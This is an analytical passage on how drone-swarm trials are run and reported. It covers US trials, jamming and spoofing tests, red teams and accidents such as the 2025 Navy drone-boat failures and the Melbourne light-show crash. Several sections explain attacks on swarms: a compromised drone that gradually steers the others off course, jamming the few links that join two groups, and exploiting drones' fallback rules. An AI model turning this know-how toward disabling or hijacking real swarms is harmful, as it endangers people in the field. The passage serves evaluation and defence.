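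During the flight, one aircraft began to behave abnormally. The team took manual control, removed it from the stack and landed it, then launched a fifty-first so that fifty would still be in the air together. Although fifty-one aircraft flew, the trial provides only one observation of a swarm of fifty. Phillips and colleagues tested a collision monitor in 140 outdoor flights, counting each drone's flight separately. Forty-eight of these came from six flights of an eight-drone swarm, so they likewise provide only six observations of a swarm.

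The school also held a contest at Camp Roberts between two swarms of ten aircraft, one running the school's software and the other running software from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Each swarm tried to get behind the other's aircraft, and an arbitrator decided whether each simulated attack had succeeded. The school's swarm won, Defense Daily reported. Unlike the fifty-aircraft flight, the contest had a clear measure of success and an opponent trying to cause failures. However, a single contest can't show whether the school's swarm won because of its software or by luck.

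### Perdix and the television crew

On October 25, 2016, three Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The drones are small enough to launch from a jet's flare dispenser. The Department of Defense said they had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", which probably means the group adjusted when drones dropped out.

The announcement includes no figures for any of these behaviors, such as how many of the 103 drones joined the swarm, how accurately they held formation or how many losses the group could absorb. The department also said the test had confirmed that the drone's commercial parts were reliable when ejected from a jet at Mach 0.6 and −10 degrees Celsius, but it gave no success or failure rate.

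A *60 Minutes* crew filmed the event. In CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*, correspondent David Martin insists that it was "a real test for a real program" and not a stunt. NAVAIR, the Navy command that helped run it, called it a "graduation exercise". The event was the third in a series that began in September 2014, according to Defense One's *DoD ramps micro-drones after successful 'swarm' test* (2017).

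Both descriptions can be fair, because people use the word "test" in two senses. In the strict sense, a test has a failure criterion fixed beforehand, and the testers report the result either way. In the looser sense, it can be a demonstration, which shows that something can happen at least once. That is useful to know, particularly when experts doubt that it is possible, and Perdix did show that jets could release about a hundred small drones that then flew as a group. But a team can repeat a demonstration until it works, or choose a calm day, and then publish only the good flight. Nothing suggests that the Perdix team did this, though readers could not tell from the announcement if it had.

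The Perdix swarm was about twice as large as the fifty-aircraft swarm that the Naval Postgraduate School had flown 14 months earlier. NAVAIR, however, quotes its Perdix test engineer as saying that the swarm was more than three times as large as any known earlier one, whether launched from the air or the ground.

### OFFSET's network and its finale

OFFSET, the program behind the launch-congestion study in the previous section, ran from 2017 to 2021. Two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each built a fleet of small aircraft and ground robots. Northrop's team took its fleet to six exercises, beginning with an indoor one at a New York fire department site in March 2018 and ending at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Another was canceled because of the pandemic.

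This repetition makes OFFSET more informative than a single large flight. At the fourth exercise, DARPA's experimenters gave the teams an analysis of their data after every run, and the teams used it to change their approach for the next, according to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020). This is a good way to improve a swarm but a poor way to estimate how often it fails, because ten runs with changes in between test ten slightly different swarms once each.

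The most useful failure involved the radio network. Northrop's team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, which connects every robot to a fixed access point, and found that concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. The team then bought mesh radios, which let robots relay each other's messages, but kept the standard messaging software of ROS 2, a widely used robotics toolkit. That combination worked only up to a few tens of robots. With more, so many radios transmitted at once that they interfered with each other and messages were lost. The software resent the lost messages, which crowded the channel further, until the network was practically unusable. Taranta and colleagues say that at the third exercise, at Camp Shelby, Mississippi, in December 2019, they learned more about how badly their original network scaled.

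Part of the reason is that message traffic grows much faster than the fleet. If every robot sends each update separately to every other robot, one round of updates takes 380 transmissions for 20 robots and 39,800 for 200. After the software's supplier failed to solve the problem, the team wrote its own messaging system, in which a robot transmits each update once to the whole group. Two hundred robots then need 200 transmissions per round, plus some relaying. The system doesn't check whether routine updates arrive, and robots resend important messages only when a receiver reports a gap.

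Every radio worked throughout, so this was a coordination failure, and a trial with 20 robots would have missed it. With this combination of radios and software, the trouble described in the warning about shared radio channels started somewhere above a few tens of robots, well below the program's goal of hundreds.

For the finale, Northrop's team brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. The target was for one operator to command at least 150 vehicles at once. The number in use rose over the two weeks as the team repaired and revived vehicles, and by the end 174 were operating together, 84 of them aircraft. The trial therefore met a target set in advance, which most large swarm trials have not done.

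The target covers only the number of vehicles, though, not what they accomplished. The mission had four phases, beginning with reconnaissance and ending with the capture of key terrain. Northrop's fleet took part mainly in the first, because its ground robots couldn't locate themselves accurately enough to enter buildings. It did well at reconnaissance, detecting about 600 of the planted objects in roughly the first 20 minutes of a run with 100 vehicles.

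The swarm also needed more people than the phrase "one operator" implies. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and a health engineer dealt with faulty vehicles. A field operations officer and eight or nine assistants positioned, repaired and collected them, and an engineer from the radio maker helped with the network. Counting all of these people, there was one person for every 12 or 13 vehicles. Those in the main roles were all experts on the system, and nearly all of them had been to earlier exercises. Ordinary soldiers might have managed fewer vehicles, and an operational test would try to find out whether they do.

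The design was also closer to a centrally planned fleet than to a swarm in the strict sense. When the operator ordered a search, the vehicles submitted bids based on their position, battery and health, and a central program chose among them. The team preferred this arrangement because it made the swarm more predictable and reduced radio traffic. But Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can't command a vehicle if the central program fails or can't reach that vehicle. They plan to spread the program across the vehicles. This would remove the weakness, but the Fort Campbell results would then be less reliable evidence of how the new system would behave.

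When a robot failed at a task, another had to take over, and if enough of them failed, the commander had to change the plan. Taranta and colleagues call this a cascade and blame most of it on navigation errors. They don't report how many tasks failed or how many "occasional" collisions with buildings and other obstacles there were. They also argue that the operator's difficulties came mainly from hardware errors and missing automation, and so do not reflect normal operations. This is hard to accept because the team reports sensors that drift and supposedly identical vehicles that behave differently, and both are normal for cheap drones.

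DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a larger figure of more than 300 vehicles in combined operations by the two contractors. It does not specify how many were moving at once or how far the two fleets coordinated. In the announcement, DARPA's program manager, Timothy Chung, who had earlier led the fifty-aircraft flight, said that such capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". The results give his claim some support for reconnaissance, but they mostly show what still has to improve for raiding a building.

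### Bombs with the wrong software

Keeping the right software on every vehicle was a problem throughout OFFSET. Northrop's team could update the main programs on 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes, but the low-level flight control software and its calibration took a lot of work until the end.

A mistake of this kind spoiled the first flight test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force program to make munitions share information and divide targets among themselves. In December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified glide bombs. The bombs made contact and, using priorities that planners had loaded beforehand, agreed on two targets. But somebody had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new instructions never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs flew to a fail-safe location set before the flight. The Air Force disclosed the error and tested four bombs in February 2021.

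The failure is informative, although two bombs are barely a swarm. The coordination software reached a decision, the navigation system steered to the last location it had, and the fault lay in the connection between them. Either part could easily have passed a test on its own, and the bombs could easily have passed a flight trial that measured only whether they agreed on their targets. The test also showed what the weapons do when coordination fails, which most swarm demonstrations leave out.

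### Thousands of flights, one drone at a time

The largest American trial of 2026 with published results, by number of flights, is probably a competition for single drones. It is part of the Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, most of them for one-way attacks. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports on this competition, the program's second, held at Fort Carson, Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, about 80 sorties per type on average. The Pentagon then planned to buy around 60,000 drones from the top performers.

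Harper reports company rankings in two categories, deep strike and close quarters battle, and the main performance figure is range. None of the results measures group behavior. All 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, while only 24% of drones in the first competition had reached 10. The two figures may not count the same thing, so the improvement may not be as large as it seems. A type could have "reached" 15 kilometers by doing so once in several attempts, while the earlier percentage may refer to individual drones.

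Eighty flights provide useful evidence about a single drone, far more than most swarm trials do. They don't show what happens when fifty such drones share a radio channel or choose targets among themselves. If a company later adds swarm software to a winning drone, the buyer will still have no data on how the drones behave as a group, despite having good data on range.

Two other Pentagon efforts, both announced in January 2026, are more relevant to groups of drones. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into actions by many vehicles. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with and against AI. Repeated runs are especially important for the Orchestrator because when Iannoli and colleagues had language models direct simulated drones,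 results varied a lot between identical runs. A prize also has a weakness as a test, because the best entry wins even if none is good enough. A buyer would learn more from each entry's failure rate than from the ranking.

On November 12, 2026, the US Army held a live-fire event at its Grafenwoehr training area in Germany. A drone dropped smoke on a target, and then a launcher mounted on a ground robot sent up several drones that struck it autonomously, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). The article doesn't include the number of drones, any misses, or whether the smoke marked the target or hid it, which would greatly affect how hard the strike was. It uses both "test" and "demonstration" for the event, as does Singsit's *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026), whose summary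 describes a demonstration of coordinated strikes. The drones may have coordinated, or each may have flown its own route to the target, and an outsider can't tell which without flight logs.

Trials in other countries have varied just as much in size and purpose. The Chinese state company CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, slightly more than the Perdix swarm. A British military trial reported in January 2021 used only 20 drones, but they were of five types and made more than 220 sorties over two weeks. The British approach is probably better for finding faults, since mixed aircraft and repeated flights give them more chances to appear. The flights near Bordeaux used only ten drones, but Verdoucq and colleagues published more about how that group behaved than the Department of Defense did about Perdix.

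### When does a trial count as a failure?

The table compares the published accounts of the main American trials by whether the team set a target beforehand, repeated the trial and reported failures.

| Trial | Target set beforehand | Repetition | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | Fifty aloft, with a limit on launch gaps; no limit for formation error | One flight of fifty, after smaller ones | One aircraft removed and replaced |
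| Perdix, 2016 | None given | Third event in a series | None given |
| OFFSET finale, Northrop's fleet, 2021 | At least 150 vehicles for one operator | Several runs, with growing numbers | Causes described but not counted |
| Golden Horde, 2020–2021 | Strike the targets that the bombs choose | Further tests after a correction | Software error in the first test |
| Drone Dominance, second competition, 2026 | A ranking of single drones | 1,858 sorties | Partly, through the ranking |
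| Grafenwoehr, 2026 | None given | None given | None given |

Failure rates that are missing from the public record may still have been recorded. Armed forces have good reason to hide them, since an enemy could exploit knowing that a swarm breaks up above a certain size or loses contact behind concrete. The Perdix program office may have kept extensive records of failures. But a commander, lawmaker or allied government that has seen only the announcement can't rely on records that may not exist.

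Most of the targets in the table are numbers of vehicles, which are easy to state and can be met without the swarm behaving well. None of the trials had a published limit for a group failure such as splitting, blocking or convergence on one point. This was more a matter of choice than of technology. The Naval Postgraduate School team, for example, already had a formation score, so it could have required the average error to stay below a set distance for 90% of the time, then flown the same software on several days.

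The hardest part is deciding how to score human intervention. The team met its goal of fifty aircraft aloft by removing the faulty one and launching another, but it would have failed if the goal had been for fifty aircraft to complete the flight without help. A third rule could score only whether the remaining aircraft carried on properly after the loss, which is probably what matters most for an expendable swarm. OFFSET raises the same problem on a larger scale, because Raytheon's commander sent extra orders to free stuck drones, and both fleets had crews to revive vehicles between or during runs. Each rule is reasonable for some purpose, but a team that chooses among them after the flight can nearly always find one under which the swarm passed.

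## Tests under jamming, spoofing and deception

In most published trials, nobody tried to interfere with the swarm's signals, as an enemy would. Jamming drowns out radio or satellite-navigation signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them with false ones. Both can defeat a single drone or break up a group in which every drone still works. Testing for this is hard because the law restricts jamming outdoors, and because an enemy who has watched the swarm can change the attack after the tests are over.

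### What each attack does to a group

A lone drone that loses its radio link to its operator falls back on a preset rule, such as flying on, landing or going home. A drone in a swarm may also lose contact with its neighbors. It then has to steer by their last reported positions, which soon become useless. If two drones fly in opposite directions at 10 meters per second each, the distance between them changes by 60 meters in three seconds.

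Jamming affects receivers, not transmitters, so it can also leave a drone able to send but not receive. A drone close to the jammer may receive nothing while neighbors farther away still pick up its signals. They still treat it as a member of the group, although it no longer reacts to them. Bjerknes and Winfield's wheeled robots had the most trouble with a similar case, in which a robot could not move but kept signaling.

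Satellite positioning tends to fail for many drones at once, since one jammer can cover the whole area. A lone drone without satellite positioning drifts with the wind and its own sensor errors. In a swarm whose drones keep their distance by exchanging satellite positions, each one drifts differently and may also broadcast a wrong position, causing its neighbors to avoid the wrong place.

The effect of a false navigation signal depends on how many drones receive it. Suppose it shifts the measured position of every drone 100 meters to the east. The measured distances between the drones stay correct, so a formation score doesn't drop, but the whole swarm flies 100 meters west of its planned route. If the signal reaches only half the drones, two that are about to collide may calculate that they are 100 meters apart. A tester who spoofs only one drone or the whole swarm would miss many of the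 cases in which some drones receive the signal and others don't.

Deception also works through what the drones see. A decoy that fools a single attack drone wastes only that drone, but if the drones share their sightings, it can draw many of them away from the real targets.

### How two lost links can split ten drones

*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) studies antennas that suppress signals from a jammer's direction. It warns that one disrupted link can cascade into communication loss across the network. Whether this happens depends on how the links are arranged.

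In this example, ten drones form two groups of five, A to E in the west and F to J in the east. Each drone is linked directly to every other drone in its group, which makes ten links per group. Two more links, D–F and E–G, connect the groups. Drones without a direct link can pass messages through others, so all 45 pairs can communicate.

| Links lost | Working drones | Links left | Pairs still in contact |
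|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 22 | 45 |
| Two inside the western group | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| The two across the gap | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The two crossing links make up 9% of the links, but losing them disconnects 25 of the 45 pairs of drones. Every drone still has at least four neighbors, so a drone that checks only whether it has neighbors would report no problem.

A test that removes two links at random would almost never split the swarm, because only one of the 231 possible pairs among its 22 links does so. Jamming at the same strength cuts long links before short ones, and the links across a gap are usually the longest. This is because a radio signal's power in open air falls with the square of the distance, so a signal that travels four times as far arrives with a sixteenth of the power.

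Testers can calculate the smallest number of links whose loss would split the swarm (the minimum cut, in graph theory). Here it is two, even though the drones average 4.4 links each. Calculating it for every second of a flight log would show when the swarm came close to splitting, even in flights where it never split.

Relay drones can raise or lower this number. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of swarms with mixed vehicle types, favors using high-flying, long-endurance aircraft as relays and rates this arrangement as more robust than a network of equals. It also warns that the swarm can split if a relay fails. Both can be true because a high relay has a clear view of the whole group but may be the only connection between its parts. A test of such a swarm should include losing the relay early in the mission.

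### Chambers, cables and insiders

A shielded chamber is a metal room that keeps radio signals in, usually with an absorbent lining to prevent echoes. Testers can jam real drones inside it without disrupting radios outside. They can measure how much interference a receiver tolerates and see what the drone does when it loses the signal. The room is too small for a swarm to spread out, so the long links that matter most in the ten-drone example don't exist there.

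Channel emulators solve part of this problem. Testers connect the drones' real radios by cable to a machine that weakens, delays and distorts the signals as distance and terrain would. They can then repeat exactly the same attack on two versions of the software. The machine must reproduce a path between every pair of radios, which means 1,225 paths for fifty drones. It also needs a flight simulator to supply the drones' positions, and any error in those positions affects the radio test.

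Outdoor test equipment has become more portable. *StormWave* (2026), a platform built on software-controlled radios, produced controlled, repeatable interference on the ground and between aircraft in flight. Testers can therefore compare two designs outdoors under nearly the same attack, although the wind and the drones' exact paths will still differ.

The cheapest method is to set each drone's software to ignore its satellite receiver or discard certain messages, which is legal anywhere and easy to reverse if a drone gets into trouble. But this produces a clean loss at a known moment. Under real jamming, a receiver may cut in and out or report bad positions for a while before it stops working, and a drone that handles a clean loss well may still navigate by those bad positions.

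To test a swarm against false data from one of its own members, testers load altered software onto one drone, which then sends plausible false data with valid credentials. Suppose ten drones are flying north and can all hear each other. At every step, each turns halfway toward the average heading of the other nine, but the altered drone always reports that it is flying east. At the first step, the average heading each unaltered drone receives is 10 degrees east of north, so it turns 5 degrees. Each later step closes one eighteenth of the remaining gap. After 40 steps, or 20 seconds at two updates per second, the nine unaltered drones have turned 81 degrees. Because they turned together, none of them has detected a disagreement with its unaltered neighbors.

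### What the law keeps off the range

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals, even on a company's own land. Federal agencies can jam signals for tests but must coordinate with spectrum and aviation authorities. Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 also makes deliberate interference an offense, and the British armed forces announce satellite-navigation jamming exercises in advance. A small drone company therefore needs a government partner to test its swarm outdoors under real jamming.

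The restrictions protect other people, especially those in aircraft. A transmitter on the ground has a clear radio line of sight to an airliner at 10,000 meters from as far as 400 kilometers away, and satellite-navigation signals arrive so weak that modest interference can disturb them. Testers therefore use remote ranges, short time slots and limited power.

Some conditions remain almost untested. Testers cannot jam an inhabited city for a week to see how a swarm performs among tall buildings and thousands of other transmitters. Armed forces may also be reluctant to use their best jamming techniques in the open, where foreign listeners could record them.

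Range safety also limits what jamming tests can show. An electronic fence works only while a drone has an accurate position fix, and a stop command needs a working radio link. Testers who jam everything could lose control of the drones, so they have good reason to leave a safety link unjammed. The test then can't show what the swarm does with no link. To test that, they would need another way to contain the swarm, such as flying it over a large empty area with little fuel.

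### Three drones without satellite positioning

Horyna, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)*, tested a way for a group of drones to stay in formation when it loses positioning. Each drone measures its neighbors' relative positions and calculates where it should be in the formation. It then steers to hold that place and match its neighbors' speed.

This method keeps the group together but can't keep it in place. If every drone's position *x* shifts by the same amount *c*, the distance between two drones is (*x*₁ + *c*) − (*x*₂ + *c*), which is still *x*₁ − *x*₂. A shared change in speed cancels out in the same way. On a flat map, each drone has four unknowns, two for position and two for velocity. Three drones have 12 unknowns, but relative measurements can determine only eight of them, and the other four remain no matter how many drones are added.

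The outdoor flights matched this prediction. Three quadcopters hovered using satellite positioning until the team switched them all to the new method at once. In the run the paper describes in detail, they kept their formation without colliding, but the group drifted 100 meters and reached 7 meters per second. At that speed, a swarm crosses a 100-meter safety margin in about 14 seconds. The swarm would meet a requirement to stay together but violate a requirement to stay inside a boundary.

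Horyna and colleagues also ran ten simulations of four drones with the method and ten without it. The drones using the method stayed together and drifted more slowly, while those without it drifted apart. A group of eight using the method drifted even more slowly than the group of four, because the errors in the drones' motion sensors partly canceled out. The errors cancel only if they differ between drones. A steady wind, or a batch of cheap sensors with the same fault, would make every drone drift the same way.

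However, the flights did not test the swarm under jamming. To avoid risking expensive laser scanners, the team calculated the drones' relative positions from satellite data shared by radio, then added noise to imitate a scanner. A real jammer could have blocked both the satellite data and the radio messages. The trial supports the control method, but it did not test whether cheap sensors can locate neighboring drones well enough in dust, darkness or bright sun.

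### What a percentage of lost messages leaves out

*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) examines interceptor drones that hunt as a pack. With 20% to 40% of messages lost, the pack succeeded in 85% to 90% of missions, compared with 45% to 50% for traditional pursuit. Each interceptor stores the formation plan and predicts where the target will go, so it can carry on for a while without new messages.

The result is encouraging for ordinary radio trouble, but a loss percentage does not show which messages are missing. In the ten-drone example, suppose each link fails independently in 40% of rounds. Both crossing links are down in 16% of rounds, but the chance that they stay down for five rounds in a row is about one in 10,000. A jammer that blocks only those two links causes a loss of just 9% but splits the swarm for as long as it transmits. Testers therefore need to report which drones each silence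 separated, as well as how long it lasted.

The heterogeneity review also cites a study in which drones that had learned to coordinate under simulated jamming had a 40% higher mission success rate under jamming than drones using traditional protocols. If the traditional rate was 50%, "40% higher" could mean 70% (a relative increase) or 90% (an increase in percentage points). A learned method may also be overfitted to the kind of jamming used in training, so a better test would include other kinds.

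### Attacks on robot vehicles in South Australia

The best-known official trial of autonomous vehicles under electronic attack involved ground vehicles. AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held it at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia in late 2023. The trial was called TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment.

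According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers, and interfered with their positioning and timing, to test whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected. The UK government reports many missions, including route reconnaissance.

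Dividing the roles was a strength because the attackers came from a different country than the vehicles and had less reason to go easy on them. Including network connectivity was also useful because it is a property of the group. But the public accounts don't give success rates or the number of vehicles or missions, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks stopped one mission in a hundred or half of them. The Australian announcement calls the trial a successful demonstration, but if the aim was to find weaknesses, that could be true in either case.

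The trial also says little about aircraft, which can't simply stop and wait when they lose their position.

### Counting losses in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides far more experience of jamming than any test range, but the figures are hard to use. The most widely quoted comes from a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. The report estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons combined, according to Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*. UAS Vision notes that the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers interviewed that April and May.

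The estimate that Ukraine lost about 10,000 drones a month in 2023 therefore covers all such losses, and jamming accounts for an unknown part of them. It can't be converted to a loss rate because nobody gave the number of flights. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's monthly drone use at about 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. Ten thousand losses would equal all of the monthly use in 2024 but about 5% of it in 2025. The loss and use figures probably cover different types of drone or count different things.

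Calculating a usable rate would require the number of flights and the cause of each loss. The cause is hard to establish for one-way drones because they never come back. The rate would also vary along the front. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* reports that units in quiet sectors may find small drones effective and hard to stop, while units under dense jamming find the same drones fragile. The figures also don't show what jamming does to a swarm, since most of these drones have their own pilots.

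### An opponent who has seen the last attack

Testers can use past records to estimate how often a swarm will face bad weather, because nothing the swarm does will change the weather. If gusts above a certain speed occurred on 5% of days over the past ten years, they will probably occur on about 5% of days next year. Attacks are harder to predict from past records, because an opponent chooses the next attack partly on the basis of how the last one went.

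An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose records of past attacks and tests of a new swarm give these figures:

| Attack | Share of past attacks | Swarm's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming of radio links | 90% | 95% |
| Jamming of satellite positioning | 9% | 80% |
| False data from inside the group | 1% | 10% |

If each type of attack is weighted by how often it occurred in the past, the swarm succeeds about 93% of the time. An opponent who discovers that the swarm is vulnerable to false data will use that attack whenever possible, and the success rate will then fall toward 10%. More records of past attacks would make the 93% estimate more precise, but not a better forecast. False-data attacks may have been rare only because they didn't work on earlier drones.

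Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, describe a Ukrainian unit that learned how some Russian drones react to jamming. The drones turned back toward the last place with a good signal, then advanced again when the jamming stopped. The unit could use this to hold a drone in one area until it ran out of fuel. The rule is sensible for a drone that has flown into a patch of interference, and it would probably have passed a test with steady jamming. If every drone in a swarm followed this rule, an opponent could hold up the whole group.

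The opponent's equipment changes too. On March 7, 2024, a Ukrainian expert first documented Russian attack drones guided through a thin fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. According to Molloy, Ukrainians had copied the idea a week later. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 such drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Molloy concludes that no technical advantage lasted without continuous modification.

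Expendable drones are easier for the enemy to study, because many of them come down in enemy territory. One person interviewed for an Australian Army Research Centre study described taking an engine from a captured Russian drone, fitting it to a Ukrainian one and sending it back. Whoever captures a drone may also be able to study its radio and software, including the rules it follows when it loses contact.

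### Bounds and red teams

Testers can avoid guessing the next attack by proving what the swarm can survive, whatever the opponent does. To guard against false data, each drone can discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. If at most one neighbor sends false data, every remaining value falls within the range of the honest ones, because a false value above or below that range would have been the highest or lowest report. To withstand two such neighbors, the drone discards the two highest and two lowest reports. In the earlier example, the honest drones would ignore the insider and keep flying north.

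In the network of two groups, this protection can keep the drones from agreeing on a heading even when every link works and every report is accurate. Suppose the five western drones fly north and the five eastern drones fly 40 degrees to the right of north. Drone D hears four neighbors heading north and one, F, heading 40 degrees, so it discards F's report as the highest. E discards G's report for the same reason, and the eastern drones discard the western reports as the lowest. Each group therefore keeps its own heading. Testers need to check a defense against false data in sparse networks as well as dense ones.

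A bound also depends on what the opponent can do. Suppose each of the five western drones had a link to its own partner in the east. The swarm would survive the loss of any four links, but one jammer near the gap could cut all five at once, so a count of links is the wrong limit. A better bound would cover any jammed zone up to a certain size. Testers can move such a zone across the formation in simulation and record the worst result.

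Red teams, who play the enemy, can find attacks that no proof covered. One of Molloy's interviewees recommends buying the drones an enemy is likely to use and letting the red force use them in exercises. The same principle suits jamming tests, provided the red team is independent of the swarm's builders. The team should see the result of each run and be free to change the attack before the next, while the swarm's software stays the same. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods.

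A successful red-team attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the team may have lacked time, skill or equipment. The number of attempts and days the team needed is more informative than a pass or fail. If a red team breaks a swarm in two days, a capable enemy with captured drones would probably need less than a year.

### A stated limit, or no link at all

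Testers can also state the conditions under which their results hold, or the operating envelope. For example, 20 drones might stay together at spacings of up to 100 meters, as long as no drone goes more than three seconds without a message. The US Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) similarly calls for thresholds at which a system still works with a stated likelihood of success. A commander can use the envelope to judge when the test results no longer apply, although an enemy can still create conditions outside it. The envelope is most useful if the drones themselves can detect when they are outside it. A drone can easily time how long it has gone without a message, but it may have no way to notice a convincing false position.

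Some designs avoid radio links between drones, and each drone reacts to what its own sensors detect. The heterogeneity review calls such swarms immune to jamming but less efficient at coordinating. The immunity covers only the links between drones. An enemy can still interfere with satellite positioning, if the drones use it, and with cameras, through smoke, bright light or decoys. Fiber-optic cables between drones and their operators also avoid radio, but they suit swarms less well. Molloy reports that cables catch on trees and that loose ones wrap around vehicles' wheels. If fifty drones crossed each other's paths, their cables would probably tangle.

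A swarm that has lost its radio links may not receive an order to stop, so testers have to check that it ends the mission by itself, for example after a fixed time or when it can no longer tell whether it is inside its boundary. They should run this check with the drones' radios off and their position estimates wrong, because nobody can step in under those conditions.

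## Accidents, failed exercises and combat use

Engineers can also learn from failures that no tester planned. In 2025 the US Navy had three failures with drone boats in three months. Civil investigators have examined two light shows of 500 drones each in which drones collided and fell. Ukrainian units use software that coordinates small groups of drones in combat. Few of these groups were swarms in the strict sense, and the military cases come mostly from press reports, but all of them involved real groups under real conditions. In several cases, the action meant to make one vehicle safe endangered the rest or failed.

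### Three drone-boat failures in 2025

The Navy wants a fleet of small uncrewed boats that can move in swarms without human command. Boats are easier to stop safely than aircraft, but both have much the same problems with software and remote commands.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defense company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *"We Do Fail … a Lot"* (Holliday et al., 2025) reports that more than a dozen did not follow their instructions and went into idle, that the drifting boats became a possible hazard to other vessels, and that crews were still towing them in at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of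 life".

Anduril replied that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to appear. Chomsky writes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company blamed a software fault, which it said was fixed before testing resumed. Anduril has not said publicly what the fault was.

The number of boats that failed suggests a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many vehicles at once. If each boat had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of 13 or more out of 30 failing on the same day would be less than one in a billion.

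The second failure happened on June 23, at 3:28 p.m., in a marina in southern California. Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea when one drone sped up, passed its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025) quotes a Navy command as saying the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. The Navy command did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent that signal.

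Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives a fuller account. The drone ran autonomy software from L3Harris, another defense company, which crews were supposed to leave off until the boats were well out to sea. A safety lock was meant to keep the drone from switching into autonomous mode, but an operator on the dock disabled the lock remotely by mistake, and the mode came on. That mode required the boat to stay 80 meters away from every other object, which makes sense on open water. But this boat was tied to another one, so it could not get far enough away unless the rope was longer than 80 meters. That probably explains why it surged and swerved across the towboat's bow, but not why it then turned around and sped back toward the capsized boat. Another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out.

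L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The program added a physical button on the boats that blocks such accidental commands, and a prominent display of each boat's mode. As Manson describes them, neither change would let a towboat captain take control of a runaway drone, which the captain in June had no way to do.

In July, during another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second one hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and reported it on August 20. Saronic built one of the boats, and its rival BlackSea built the other, as well as the boat in the June accident. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy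 software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, and nobody has published a detailed cause or a fix for the collision.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause is weak evidence about the cause of the July crash, because Reuters does not report that either boat was running L3Harris software, and the June accident alone could have led to the pause.

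### Five hundred drones over Melbourne

Accidents at drone light shows are better documented, because civil aviation investigators publish their findings. They show what happens when one cause affects hundreds of closely spaced aircraft, and how hard it is for a person to stop them. They can't show how a real swarm would behave under its rules, because the drones in both shows followed paths planned before takeoff.

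On July 14, 2023, an operator launched 500 small quadcopters over the harbor at Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 of them ended up in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), found that the wind was far above the 8 meters per second the drones could handle. They flew as little as 1.5 meters apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so a drone blown off its path could easily hit another.

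The crew had planned to test the show program with ten drones the night before. The wind was well above the limit, so they only hovered the drones briefly at 10 meters and landed them. The test succeeded in its main purpose, which was to check for radio interference. Wind also wrecked the show the next day.

Thirteen minutes before launch, a handheld meter on the ground read 7 meters per second. The pilot in charge remarked that it would probably be windier higher up, but launched anyway. The ATSB attributes this decision partly to workload and time pressure. The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch repositioning the show to avoid a boat's mast, with help from a colleague over the phone.

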